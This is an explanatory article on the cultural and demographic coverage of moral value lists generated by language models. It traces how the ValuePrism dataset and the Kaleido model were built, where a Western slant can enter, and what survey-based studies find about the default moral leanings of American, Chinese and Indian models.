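# Cultural and demographic coverage of values generated by language models

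## What it means for a value list to cover a population

A value list is the set of values, rights, duties or norms that a language model names as morally relevant to a situation. A model or system whose task is to write such lists is called a consideration generator. The best-known collection of value lists is ValuePrism, a dataset that Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues drew from OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023). The coverage of value lists refers to whose moral outlooks they contain. Developers use these lists to train and steer other models, so an outlook missing from the lists may also be missing from the later models.

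Take the decision to move an ageing mother into a care home. A model-style list for it might look like this:

| Kind | Consideration | Bearing on the move |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The mother's safety | supports |
| Value | The mother's independence | opposes |
| Value | The caregiver's own well-being | supports |
| Right | The mother's right to decide where she lives | depends |
| Right | The mother's right to adequate care | supports |
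| Duty | Duty to see that she is well looked after | supports |
| Duty | Duty to respect her wishes | depends |

The list is hypothetical, though its proportions follow ValuePrism, which averages about three values, two duties and one or two rights per situation. Current tests include similar cases. In one story from *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), a woman named Anika wants a paid agency to take over her family's care of its elders, and the researchers ask the model for every morally relevant feature it can identify. A dilemma in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) comes from an eldest child with a career opportunity abroad and ageing parents who are visibly struggling.

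### What some readers would find absent

The women interviewed in Norway for *The Morality of Care* (Shrestha, Arora and colleagues, 2024) would probably notice gaps in the table that many readers would miss. All 19 looked after older relatives and belonged to the Ahmadiyya, a Muslim minority whose members in Norway are mostly of Pakistani origin. Most thought it natural for families to provide the care. Many regarded it as a religious duty, and some felt answerable to God for it. Several spoke of repaying parents who had struggled as migrants. Many also feared gossip if they sought an alternative to family care, because a family's standing in the community depends partly on how it treats its older members. The table has no line for providing care oneself, obeying God, repaying parents or protecting the family's good name.

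Similar considerations appear in other faiths and places. Vietnamese carers in *It's extremely hard but it's not a burden* spoke of repaying their parents, and Buddhism gave families a further reason, since caring for parents earns merit for this life and the next. The Sharia scholars in *Islam and Mental Disorders of the Older Adults* repeatedly cited a Quranic verse that joins kindness to aged parents with the worship of God alone. In *Expectations, realities and challenges of good dementia care for Turkish migrants*, professionals of Turkish background in Germany described heavy social pressure on Turkish families, especially on daughters and daughters-in-law. They said a nursing home was more or less the expected course for people without a migration background, and one attributed this to Germans' respect for autonomy. A community worker in *End-of-life dementia care* predicted that other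 South Asians would call a couple selfish and disgusting for placing the husband's father in a home.

Filial duty can also count in favour of moving a parent into a nursing home. Wu (2023), in *Negotiating filial care in transitions*, did fieldwork in two nursing homes in an eastern Chinese city between 2016 and 2021. Placing a parent in such a home has long been stigmatised as unfilial, and both parent and child lose face. Yet relatives had come to describe it as a way of being filial, because they expected the parent to live longer there. One resident, aged 83, said she had moved in out of consideration for her busy sons. Stereotypes about filial families also do harm. Nair, Spencer and colleagues (2026), in *Key factors influencing post-diagnostic support and care planning for people with dementia*, note that health and care staff may assume South Asian communities care for their own members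 and need no outside help. A filial reader would find filial duty missing from the table, whether it favours the move or opposes it.

### Values, rights and duties

Sorensen and colleagues define the three kinds of entry in everyday terms. Values are goods or ideals that people pursue or cherish for their own sake, such as well-being, justice or freedom. Duties are obligations a person owes to others or to society, regardless of what that person wants. They can arise from a relationship or a social role, are not easily overridden by competing concerns, and may justify blame when breached. Rights are entitlements or claims a person has against others or against society, and can be positive, such as a right to receive care, or negative, such as a right not to be harmed.

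Listing a right and its matching duty separately can count one consideration twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* sets out the standard analysis, which goes back to the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. On this analysis, one person has a claim that another do something exactly when the other owes the first a duty to do it. If the mother's right to adequate care is a claim against her child, it is the same consideration as the child's duty to see that she is well looked after. If the claim is against the state, the matching duty is the state's, and the two lines are separate considerations. Her right to decide where she lives and the duty to respect her wishes form another matching pair. If each pair counts as one, the seven lines of the table hold five separate considerations.

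Listing a parent's rights, however broadly worded, would not cover a duty that a person owes to God rather than to the parent. Duties also differ in how binding they are. According to *Translation of bioethics across cultural borders*, people in the West often frame family care as a personal choice, while Confucian ethics makes it a non-negotiable duty. An entry such as "duty to care for one's mother" fits both views, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

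### Pluralism without relativism

Setting several considerations side by side fits with value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct moral values that do not all reduce to one. Monists reply that a single supervalue, such as pleasure, underlies the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) reviews an argument for pluralism that starts from regret. A daughter may judge the care home to be the right choice and still reasonably regret what she gave up, which is hard to explain if the home simply offered more of the same good. One daughter in Wu's study cried the night before her mother went in. Monists can use value lists too, since nearly everyone accepts that there are many values in everyday choices, and a hedonist can regard each of them as a route to pleasure.

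Pluralism does not imply relativism, the claim that no moral system is more correct than another. In *Moral pluralism*, Weinstock (1998) writes that pluralists, unlike relativists, accept rational constraints on what can count as a moral value. A pluralist may therefore remove a value from a list even though many people hold it. Political pluralism is a separate view about how far governments may restrict people in acting on their values.

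The distinction affects what counts as a complete list. A philosopher might want the list to include every consideration that really matters in the care-home case, while someone who studies coverage wants every consideration that certain people think matters, which can be studied through interviews and surveys. Sorensen and colleagues are inspired by pluralism but don't take a side in the philosophical dispute. Researchers doing an empirical study don't need to take a side either, but they still have to decide whom to ask.

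### How moral outlooks differ between societies

Psychologists long studied a narrow set of people. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) introduced the acronym WEIRD for societies that are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They cited an analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, which found that 96 per cent of research subjects came from Western industrialized countries, home to 12 per cent of the world's population, and 68 per cent came from the United States. They also reviewed comparative studies of perception, fairness, reasoning and morality, and found that WEIRD subjects were frequent outliers and so a poor basis for claims about people in general.

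For morality they drew on a scheme by the anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues, who distinguished three ethics. In an ethic of autonomy, morality concerns justice, individual rights and avoiding harm to others. In an ethic of community, it concerns meeting the obligations of one's role in a family or social order. In an ethic of divinity, people have something holy within them that they must not degrade, so food, sex or hygiene can be moral matters even when nobody is harmed. Western subjects typically rely mainly on the first ethic, while non-Western adults, and religious conservatives in the West, draw on a wider range. Almost everything in the care-home table belongs to the ethic of autonomy. Providing care oneself, repayment and the family's good name belong to community, and a duty to God comes closest to divinity.

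The scheme describes differences in emphasis, and Henrich and colleagues expect people everywhere to share much of their basic psychology. In *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, Baumard and Sperber (2010) suggest that results in economic games, for example, may vary because participants in different places interpret the situation differently, even if there is no deep psychological difference between them. Two daughters with identical values could likewise disagree about the move to a care home because "care home" brings different things to mind. Wu reports that welfare institutions in China long housed old people with no children, income or relatives, and that people pictured them as places of abandonment.

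### Four questions about a list

Researchers who want to know whether a list suits people can put at least four questions to them:

- Is this item a reasonable thing to consider?
- Do you agree with it yourself?
- Is anything of yours missing?
- Does the list describe your view correctly?

Suppose Nadia, who holds the considerations that the women in Norway voiced, reads the table. She finds every line reasonable and agrees with all of them, including that her mother's safety matters, that her mother should have a say, and that Nadia's own health counts for something. The list therefore scores perfectly on both reasonableness and agreement, but when asked what is missing, she can immediately name four things.

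Her answer to the last question is less obvious. The table lists a duty to see that the mother is well looked after as a reason for the move. Nadia recognises a duty in nearly those words, but hers is to do the looking after herself, which she sees as a reason against the move. She ticked "agree" because the sentence is true, though incomplete. Adding more items would not necessarily fix this. If the list gained a line on family reputation saying that daughters give care out of fear of gossip, Nadia might find her view included but badly described. A few of the women in Norway insisted that they cared for their parents because caring is in a woman's nature, and denied that community pressure was the reason.

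People can only rate the values they are shown, so their agreement with a list cannot reveal what it omits. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, make the same point about preference data, which can come from diverse participants and still cover only the narrow range of opinions they had a chance to express. Disagreement with an item does not prove that the list is faulty, either. Nadia's unbelieving brother would reject obedience to God as a reason for himself, but might still think it reasonable for the family to consider. If the aim is Overton pluralism, in which a single response presents the range of reasonable views on a question, a good list will contain values that many readers do not share.

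Sorensen and colleagues asked a demographically varied group of annotators whether they agreed with each item and whether they noticed a missing perspective. The answers are relevant to the second and third questions above, but they don't show whether an item meant the same thing to an annotator who agreed with it as it did in the list. The question about missing perspectives is also ambiguous, because an annotator may answer for herself or for people she imagines.

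### Coverage, validity and the reference population

Wu and Bodhwani set out two measures that make the idea of a complete list more exact. Both compare the model's list with the considerations held in a reference population, the people whose views decide whether a list counts as complete. Coverage is the share of the population's considerations that appear in the model's list. Validity is the share of the considerations in the model's list that people in the population hold. Wu and Bodhwani insist on using the measures together, because a model can raise its coverage by producing more items, including ones that nobody holds. They also want duplicates removed before counting, which is why the two right-and-duty pairs in the care-home table matter.

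Neither measure can be calculated until someone names the population. Suppose interviews in one town turn up six considerations about care homes, the five in the table plus cost. The list then covers five of the six, and all of its items are valid. Now suppose a religious community elsewhere holds eight considerations. Its members share four of the five in the table but, unlike Nadia, give no weight to the caregiver's own well-being. They also hold the four that Nadia found missing. For this community, the same list covers half of the considerations, and one of its five items is not valid.

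When the two groups are pooled, coverage depends on how many people must hold a consideration for it to count. If one person is enough, the list covers five of ten. If a majority is required, and the religious community makes up a tenth of the total, its four additions are excluded and the list again covers five of six. Wu and Bodhwani describe a similar problem with the frequency of answers. In their example, two groups of equal size choose an option 80 per cent and 20 per cent of the time, and a model swaps the two figures. The overall share is still 50 per cent, so the aggregate is correct even though the model is badly wrong about both groups.

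Measured coverage also depends on what the coder counts as a match. A coder who accepts "see that she is well looked after" as a match for "care for her myself" will count five of the religious community's eight considerations as covered instead of four.

Real populations also contain smaller populations with different values. Shrestha and colleagues put the number of Ahmadi Muslims in Norway at about 1,200. They are a minority within the Pakistani Muslim minority of a country where most people regard formal elder care as normal, so a list could be complete for Norway as a whole and still lack many of their values. They also differ among themselves. Some of the women thought it unfair to expect care from a daughter-in-law, while others accepted it as her responsibility. In group interviews and interviews at the mosque, participants said more about the community's norms and less about the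 difficulties of caring, so a reference set built only from those conversations would give too little weight to the difficulties.

Each further division of a population by age, gender or religion leaves fewer respondents to estimate from, which may help to explain a gap in the research. Wu and Bodhwani surveyed work available up to October 2026 and found 29 studies that stated both a pluralistic aim and an empirical human reference. Four of them examined the range of views in a whole population, and none did so for separate countries or for subgroups.

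## How a value list is produced and where a slant can enter

ValuePrism is useful for tracing where a slant can enter a value list because Sorensen and colleagues published their prompt, filters and selection procedure. Between 2021 and 2023, visitors to a public website typed in situations. From May to July 2023, GPT-4 wrote 218,000 values, rights and duties for 31,000 of them. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on these to write lists for new situations. An outlook could be lost at any of these steps, and later steps are unlikely to restore it.

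### Who typed the situations

The website was a demo of Delphi, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that gives a short moral verdict, such as "it's rude", on any situation a visitor describes. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million moral judgments, mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). ValuePrism used only the visitors' descriptions, so the slant in Delphi's verdicts did not pass directly into it.

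The visitors were not a representative sample of any population. The institute meant the demo mainly for AI researchers, but according to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, it went viral in October 2021 and drew three million unique queries within weeks. Many people were trying to make it fail, and Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how easily they got racist, sexist or pro-genocidal answers from it.

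When Sorensen and colleagues sorted their 31,000 situations by topic, the largest group, with 732 entries, was about stealing bread to relieve hunger. Killing a bear, killing or saving mosquitoes, the trolley problem and ignoring a phone call were also in the top ten. Jiang and colleagues' account of Delphi also uses bears and phone calls as stock examples, so some visitors were probably varying examples they had seen.

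The choice of situations limits which considerations can appear. GPT-4 is unlikely to mention a daughter-in-law's duties or a rule about fasting when given a situation about killing a bear. For these to come up, someone first has to describe a household or a fast in English.

### What the filters removed

The researchers started from 1.3 million queries and kept about one in forty. They had the language model Flan-T5 label each query, guided by a few examples they had chosen, and dropped any it labelled as not an action or not relevant to morality. But people disagree about what concerns morality, and a model may wrongly exclude queries about food or hygiene, which can be moral matters in an ethic of divinity. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi labelled eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka "normal", though people there consider it unclean and offensive. If Flan-T5 made the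 same mistake, the filter would have removed such a query. However, the filter does not seem to have been very strict, since it kept "Opening the refrigerator without apologising".

A keyword search then removed questions, so "Putting my mother in a care home" would pass but "Should I put my mother in a care home?" would not. People with a real decision to make may be more likely to ask a question, while someone testing a machine will readily type a phrase like "Killing a potato to save a frog", which is in the dataset.

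The last filter dealt with toxic, obscene or sexually explicit material, which made up a disproportionate share of the queries. Sorensen and colleagues took 95 per cent of their situations from queries with less such material and sampled the other 5 per cent from the rest. This made the wording more varied, raising the ratio of distinct word pairs to the length of the data from 0.23 to 0.36. But varied wording doesn't guarantee varied moral outlooks, and filtering by an automatic toxicity label could also reduce the number of sincere queries about sexuality or hostility towards a minority. Visitors to the demo did raise such subjects. Of the 78,131 demo queries that Jiang and colleagues picked for further training, partly by keyword, about 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race, and 30,000 other identities such as religion and nationality.

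### One prompt for every situation

GPT-4 received the same English instructions each time to provide "any and all potentially relevant values that people may hold", including values that oppose each other. It had to explain each value in one to three sentences and mark whether the value supported the action, opposed it or could do either. The instructions named no country, religion or group, so whose values came up depended on GPT-4's defaults.

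The definitions in the prompt could also slant the lists. None of their sample values is religious, and they define duties as owed to others or to society, which does not easily cover a duty to God or to one's ancestors. However, GPT-4 did not always keep to this definition. For the situation "robbing for eating", it listed a duty to survive, which it described as a duty to ourselves.

The prompt also divided duties into perfect and imperfect ones, a distinction from Western moral philosophy. A perfect duty is owed to a specific person, such as the author whose work one must not plagiarise, while an imperfect duty, such as charity to the poor, has no specific claimant. Family obligations were hard to classify this way. For "Calling your dad on his birthday", GPT-4 listed a duty to care for one's father's emotional well-being and labelled it imperfect, even though it is owed to a specific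 person. Sorensen and colleagues ignored these labels when they built the final dataset, but the distinction may still have affected the lists because GPT-4 had to classify every duty as it wrote.

### The teacher model

A teacher model is a model whose output is used to train another. Sorensen and colleagues chose GPT-4 as the teacher partly because they had the informal impression that they could write more accurate lists themselves but that GPT-4 often left out less. They also chose it for its cost, since crowdworkers would have been too expensive at this scale and GPT-4 produced the whole dataset for $1,043.80.

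The researchers warn that data from GPT-4 may be limited to the values of majority groups. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) partly supports this concern. It compared language models with people on real moral dilemmas and found that the models matched human judgments where people largely agreed, but missed much of the range of judgments where people disagreed. However, that study concerned moral advice, and a prompt that asks for every relevant value may elicit more values than a request for advice.

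GPT-4's lists in ValuePrism cover more than the ethic of autonomy. Their ten largest topics include respect for autonomy and the right to property, but also duties towards family and towards the community. Any slant may lie in how general the entries are. The dataset has 97,700 values but only 4,200 different ones, so each appears about 23 times on average. A value as specific as "not giving the neighbours cause to gossip about our daughters" can't recur in thousands of situations the way "respect" can.

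### How Kaleido chooses from 100 candidates

Sorensen and colleagues made Kaleido in five sizes by training Flan-T5 further on ValuePrism. For a new situation, the system generates the model's 100 most probable candidates, then discards most of them. The standard version keeps about eight.

The main test is a relevance score, which is Kaleido's estimate of the probability that a candidate is relevant. Training it required examples of relevant and irrelevant considerations, but the researchers had no human labels of relevance. They counted everything GPT-4 had listed for a situation as relevant to it, and drew the irrelevant examples from its lists for other situations. Suppose GPT-4 lists a duty to honour one's parents for a wedding, but not for a move to a care home. The duty can then enter the training data for the care home only as an irrelevant example, even if people would consider it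 relevant. As Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, the score is closer to a prediction of what GPT-4 would list than of what people would find relevant.

They also tested how well Kaleido's relevance scores match human judgments. For each of about 700 items, they collected 18 judgments and compared the share of people who called the item relevant with Kaleido's score. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.31, depending on the size of the model, which means the score accounts for only 6 to 10 per cent of the variation in human judgments. These figures may slightly understate Kaleido's accuracy, because the annotators' answers were nearly all alike and left little variation to predict. GPT-4 had written every item, so the test doesn't show how well Kaleido scores considerations that GPT-4 never lists.

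Once the candidates have scores, the selection works like this:

1. Rank the candidates from the highest relevance score to the lowest.
2. Take the next one, and discard it if its score is below the threshold for its type (value, right or duty).
3. Compare it with the items of the same type already on the list, both by shared words and by similarity of meaning, which a second model estimates.
4. Add it to the list if it is below both similarity limits.

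GPT-4's lists also influence the thresholds. Sorensen and colleagues searched for the settings that made Kaleido's output overlap most with the lists GPT-4 had written for a separate set of situations.

### A worked example

This example returns to the care-home decision, with invented scores for six candidate duties. The assumed relevance threshold is 0.50, and the assumed limit on similarity of meaning is 0.75. The example leaves out the comparison of shared words to keep it short.

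| Candidate duty | Relevance score | Highest similarity to a duty already listed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To see that one's mother is well looked after | 0.95 | none listed yet | kept |
| To respect her wishes | 0.90 | 0.40 | kept |
| To look after one's mother oneself | 0.70 | 0.85 | removed as a near-duplicate |
| To repay one's parents | 0.55 | 0.45 | kept |
| To keep the house in good repair | 0.35 | not compared | removed as irrelevant |
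| To obey God by caring for one's parents | 0.30 | not compared | removed as irrelevant |

Nadia's duty to look after her mother herself passes the relevance test but is dropped as too similar to the general duty, which ranks higher because GPT-4 lists it more readily. The general duty favours the move to the care home, which the dropped duty opposes. Her duty to God falls below the relevance threshold, and would even if everyone in her community held it, because the calculation uses no human opinions.

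Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would admit the duty to God, but also the duty to keep the house in good repair, which few people would think relevant. It would still leave out the duty to provide the care oneself. Including that duty would require raising the similarity limit above 0.85, which would also admit more rewordings of items already on the list.

Kaleido compares duties only with duties and rights only with rights, so the mother's right to adequate care could stay on the list next to the matching duty. It can therefore remove a distinct moral view and still keep a duplicate.

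Sorensen and colleagues tested looser settings by having crowdworkers compare versions of Kaleido with GPT-4 on 200 situations. The crowdworkers judged the standard version's list more complete than GPT-4's 65 per cent of the time. Removing the relevance filter raised this to 81 per cent but lowered overall preference for Kaleido from 56 to 52 per cent. A version that kept the filter and used looser settings throughout did better on both measures, with 86 per cent for completeness and 58 per cent overall. Its lists were also longer, averaging 11 items instead of 8, and people often prefer longer output, so length may explain part of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that settings tuned to match GPT-4's lists are stricter than readers want.

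### What the quality check asked

The researchers first had three crowdworkers rate GPT-4's items for each of about 3,000 situations, a tenth of the dataset. All three approved 91 per cent of the items. To count as good, an item had to be relevant, sensible and reasonable. The researchers told the crowdworkers to consider whether someone else could find it reasonable, even if they themselves disagreed. An item could therefore pass without any of the three holding it, let alone a large share of some population.

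Individual crowdworkers approved 97 per cent of items. If three people each approve 97 per cent independently, all three will approve about 91 per cent (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97), which is the figure the study found. The raters evidently agreed that the output was good in general but hardly agreed at all on which items were bad. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.04, though Sorensen and colleagues point out that kappa is often low when nearly all the answers are the same.

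The form also invited crowdworkers to add missing values, rights or duties, and they did so 0.35 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that people could not easily think of omissions. They may be right, but few people would be expected to fill in an optional box on a form that could contain 17 items with two questions each. The instructions also did not ask crowdworkers to draw on their own faith or upbringing. When a separate study asked 613 people whether any perspective of theirs was missing, far more of them reported a gap. The researchers' other checks, which compared the rights with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and looked for contrived reasons for extreme actions, did not ask people what was missing.

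### What later datasets changed

ValuePrism is still in use. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) includes it among its source datasets, and Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rebuilt it to train models that give several perspectives in one answer. They mainly changed how duplicates were removed. A similarity filter flagged pairs of explanations, and a language model then checked each pair three times for whether both expressed the same perspective. If at least two checks found that they did, the procedure removed one of the two. This procedure compares rights with duties, so it can catch the duplicates that Kaleido misses, and because the model reads both sentences, it might keep Nadia's duty to provide the care herself. A language model also wrote new perspectives wherever a situation had fewer than five. The share of samples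 without redundancy rose from 48 to 91 per cent.

The situations and original considerations still date from 2023. Fu and colleagues call the machine-written items "human reference perspectives" and reward a model for matching them, so a model could earn the full reward for coverage even if it missed everything GPT-4 missed.

Other projects use a language model to write the situations. For *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), GPT-4o wrote both the scenarios and the possible actions. For *Geometry of Values* (2026), researchers thought up 20 everyday settings, such as family and the workplace, and GPT-4o turned them into 4,000 dilemmas. The teacher model therefore shapes the situations too, although neither project depends on what visitors to a website typed. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) adds a manual review and assesses whether the model-written alternatives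 are acceptable by deontological, utilitarian and virtue-ethical criteria, which represent the three main families of theory in Western academic ethics.

Another option is to use several teacher models. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) drew its dilemmas from o4-mini, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet to avoid bias. But its prompt asked for generic names and places to keep out specific cultural references, and local duties are unlikely to come up without such details.

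Some datasets replace the open list with fixed categories. Each of the 1,079 dilemmas in *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) has one option for each of six moral foundations, which are categories from psychology that include loyalty and sanctity as well as care and fairness. Every dilemma therefore offers something beyond the ethic of autonomy. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) allows only four values, all from medical ethics: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. (Its benchmark is also called VALUEPRISM but is unrelated to the dataset by Sorensen and colleagues.) Fixed categories can also introduce a slant. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) acknowledges that its English prompts and its dictionary of moral foundations impose a mainly Western framing.

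*C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) changed almost every step. Its corpus contains 257,609 rules of thumb, one-sentence norms that join a judgment to an action. Much of the material comes from Chinese sources, including the newspaper *People's Daily* and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, though about a quarter of the initial rules came from two English-language collections. The teacher model, Qwen2.5-72B, is also Chinese. The framework replaces values, rights and duties with 12 core socialist values, which the researchers expanded into 50 narrower ones. Two annotators reviewed each of 36,000 rules, with high agreement.

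C-VARC's review could also exclude outlooks. Annotators checked whether each rule conflicted with the framework and, where possible, rewrote those that did, regardless of how many people in China might hold the original view. They found only 204 conflicting rules among the 36,000, but Qwen had already screened the source material against the same framework.

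## Which societies' values models favour by default

The lists in ValuePrism depended on GPT-4's default leaning, meaning the values its answers favour when the prompt names no culture or group. To measure a model's default leaning, researchers usually give it a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered, then see which countries' answers are closest to the model's.

Studies of models' default values mostly use three questionnaires. According to *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), the World Values Survey asks samples of the general population around the world social, political and ethical questions in local languages. In one set of 19 questions, people rate how justifiable acts such as divorce or terrorism are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). In the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, people rate how well 36 statements describe them, covering care, equality, proportionality,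 loyalty, authority and purity. The Portrait Values Questionnaire is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include benevolence, tradition and power.

### A worked example

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave each model the first two questionnaires 20 times, averaged its answers to each question and compared these averages with each human participant's answers. The invented ratings below show the calculation for four acts from the World Values Survey. The figures in brackets show how far each rating is from its column's average.

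| Act | Model | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 8 (+3) | 7 (+3) | 4 (+1) |
| Homosexuality | 9 (+4) | 6 (+2) | 1 (−2) |
| Parents beating children | 1 (−4) | 2 (−2) | 5 (+2) |
| Claiming benefits one is not entitled to | 2 (−3) | 1 (−3) | 2 (−1) |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Some people rate every act low. Using the bracketed figures removes that habit and leaves only which acts a person finds more acceptable than others. Multiplying the model's figure by the person's for each act and adding the results gives 34 for person A and −10 for person B. Dividing each total by the product of the two columns' lengths gives the similarity. A column's length is the square root of the sum of its squared figures, which is about 7.07 for the model, 5.10 for A and 3.16 for B. The model's similarity is therefore 0.94 to A and −0.45 to B.

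This measure, called cosine similarity, is 1 when two sets of answers follow the same pattern and −1 when they follow opposite patterns. Haslett and colleagues also adjusted for how widely each person's ratings were spread, which doesn't change the result. The average score across all participants from a country shows how similar the model's answers are to theirs.

### Chinese and American models

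Earlier studies had already found that models express values close to Western ones. Atari and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT models answered the World Values Survey more like people from countries culturally similar to the United States. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another study, in which the values of five GPT models were close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. But almost all of this evidence came from American-made models.

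Haslett and colleagues compared ten Chinese-made models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with ten American ones, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The human answers came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants for the World Values Survey. Both groups of models answered more like the Americans than like the Chinese participants on both questionnaires. On the World Values Survey, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese participants, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a model's origin made no detectable difference. Five models always refused to rate some acts, such as abortion, so the main World Values Survey comparison covers only 15 models.

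The gap on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire came from the care statements. Models and Americans rated these above all the others, while Chinese participants gave them average ratings. Removing the statements about loyalty or authority widened the gap, so the models' American leaning did not come from giving those values too little weight. On the World Values Survey, models and Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese participants did, and beating children and wrongly claiming benefits as less justifiable.

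The Chinese participants also differed among themselves. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, their average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. But all 20 models leaned much further towards Americans than that average did.

The result is surprising because the Chinese government requires models to embody socialist values. Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the causes, since developers keep their training data secret. Possible causes are that about half the text on the web is in English and that training a model to be harmless may push it towards care. Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the output of American models, which could have passed on those models' values, much as Kaleido learned from GPT-4 what counts as relevant.

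### Models built for India

Several developers have trained models for Indian users. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six of these with six global models. They placed the models on a cultural map that condenses ten questions from the World Values Survey into two axes, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. No model fell in the same quarter of the map as India, and the United States was closer to India than any of the Indian models was.

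The second test used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question, the researchers calculated how far the model tilted towards either country:

tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) ÷ (1 − similarity between India and the US)

The divisor is the largest tilt possible on that question. Suppose a model's answers have a similarity of 0.50 to India's and 0.62 to America's, and the two countries' answers have a similarity of 0.60 to each other. The tilt is −0.12 ÷ 0.40, or −0.30, so the model's answers are 30 per cent of the way from neutral to fully American. Sarvam-M, the Indian model closest to India on the map, leaned 22 per cent towards the United States, further than the global model it was built from. No model leaned significantly towards India.

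When asked about military rule, 30 per cent of Indians called it a very good way to govern and 17 per cent called it very bad, while 63 per cent of Americans called it very bad. Sarvam-M put 98 per cent of its probability on "very bad". This was closer to the American answers than to the Indian ones, but it didn't reflect the disagreement among Americans either.

All the models also answered questions about Indian customs less accurately than questions about American ones, by an average of 16 percentage points. In three of four cases, an Indian model scored lower on the Indian questions than the global model it came from. These gaps matter for value lists because a model is unlikely to list a custom it hasn't learned. However, apart from GPT-4o, the models were fairly small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, and larger ones may answer more accurately.

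### The values that 44 models share

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured Schwartz's values with more realistic material. They took 104 questions that people had asked chatbots, an online forum or an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. Then 681 people rated how similar replies were to their own thoughts and filled in Schwartz's questionnaire. A reply could serve as a measure of tradition, for example, if people who valued tradition tended to identify with it.

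When 44 models rated the same replies, most scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction, and lowest on tradition, power and achievement. The low score for tradition matters most for value lists because tradition covers religious and inherited customs, including much of what Nadia found missing from the care-home table. But the scores are relative, so a low score means only that the models gave tradition less weight than other values. The raters were also English speakers, and the study did not compare countries, so it can't show which society's values the models' ranking resembles.

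### Differences that shrink or grow

A model may also make countries look more alike than they are. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, tested this by comparing how probable models found sentences that name a country, such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable", with how probable they found the same sentences with "never" in place of "always". On a scale from −1 to 1, the average variance between countries was 0.075 in the World Values Survey but only 0.004 to 0.021 in the models. The researchers counted missing survey answers as zero, although the survey's answer scale starts at 1. This lowers the average of any country where many people declined to answer and may exaggerate the differences between countries in the survey. More importantly, the models were old and very small, with at most 774 million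 parameters.

The same group got better results from larger models. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.50 with the World Values Survey and 0.62 with a survey by the Pew Research Center. These figures pool countries and topics, though, so a model could get a good correlation by rating divorce as more acceptable than theft, even if it gave every country the same ratings. The study therefore shows that larger models match surveyed moral opinion better overall, but not that they have stopped flattening the differences between countries.

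Models can also exaggerate differences between groups. Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer as people from various groups and compared its answers with a European survey. Left-wing people scored 0.03 points higher than right-wing people on hedonism in the survey, but 0.74 points higher in GPT-4o's answers.

### What the prompt language changes

The language of the prompt does not appear to be the main source of a model's leaning. Haslett and colleagues found that matching the prompt language to the participants' country raised similarity by only about 0.04 on the World Values Survey and 0.02 on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, while the gaps between Chinese and American participants were about 0.3 and 0.18. Agarwal and colleagues found that asking in Hindi moved the Indian models 18 per cent closer to India on the cultural map, but they got closer by moving towards the United States.

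Translating a questionnaire can move a model's answers in the wrong direction. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to four models in eight languages. According to Haslett and colleagues' summary, the models rated purity higher in languages such as English and French than in Chinese or Japanese. Low purity ratings are part of the Western leaning, so the models looked more Western on this point when they answered in an Eastern language.

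*Clash of Languages* (2026) reports a similar lack of pattern in politics. It found that models' political neutrality shifts with the prompt language, but that no language has a fixed lean. A gap between two languages on one topic may narrow or reverse on another. The researchers also looked for a link between these shifts and the answers that speakers of each language gave in the World Values Survey, but found none on any topic after correcting for the number of tests.

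In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined the moral verdicts of 13 open models and the reasons behind them. They gave the models dilemmas in six languages and compared the verdicts with those of people who had judged the dilemmas in the same language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Changing the language therefore changed the verdicts but did not make them fit local judgments.

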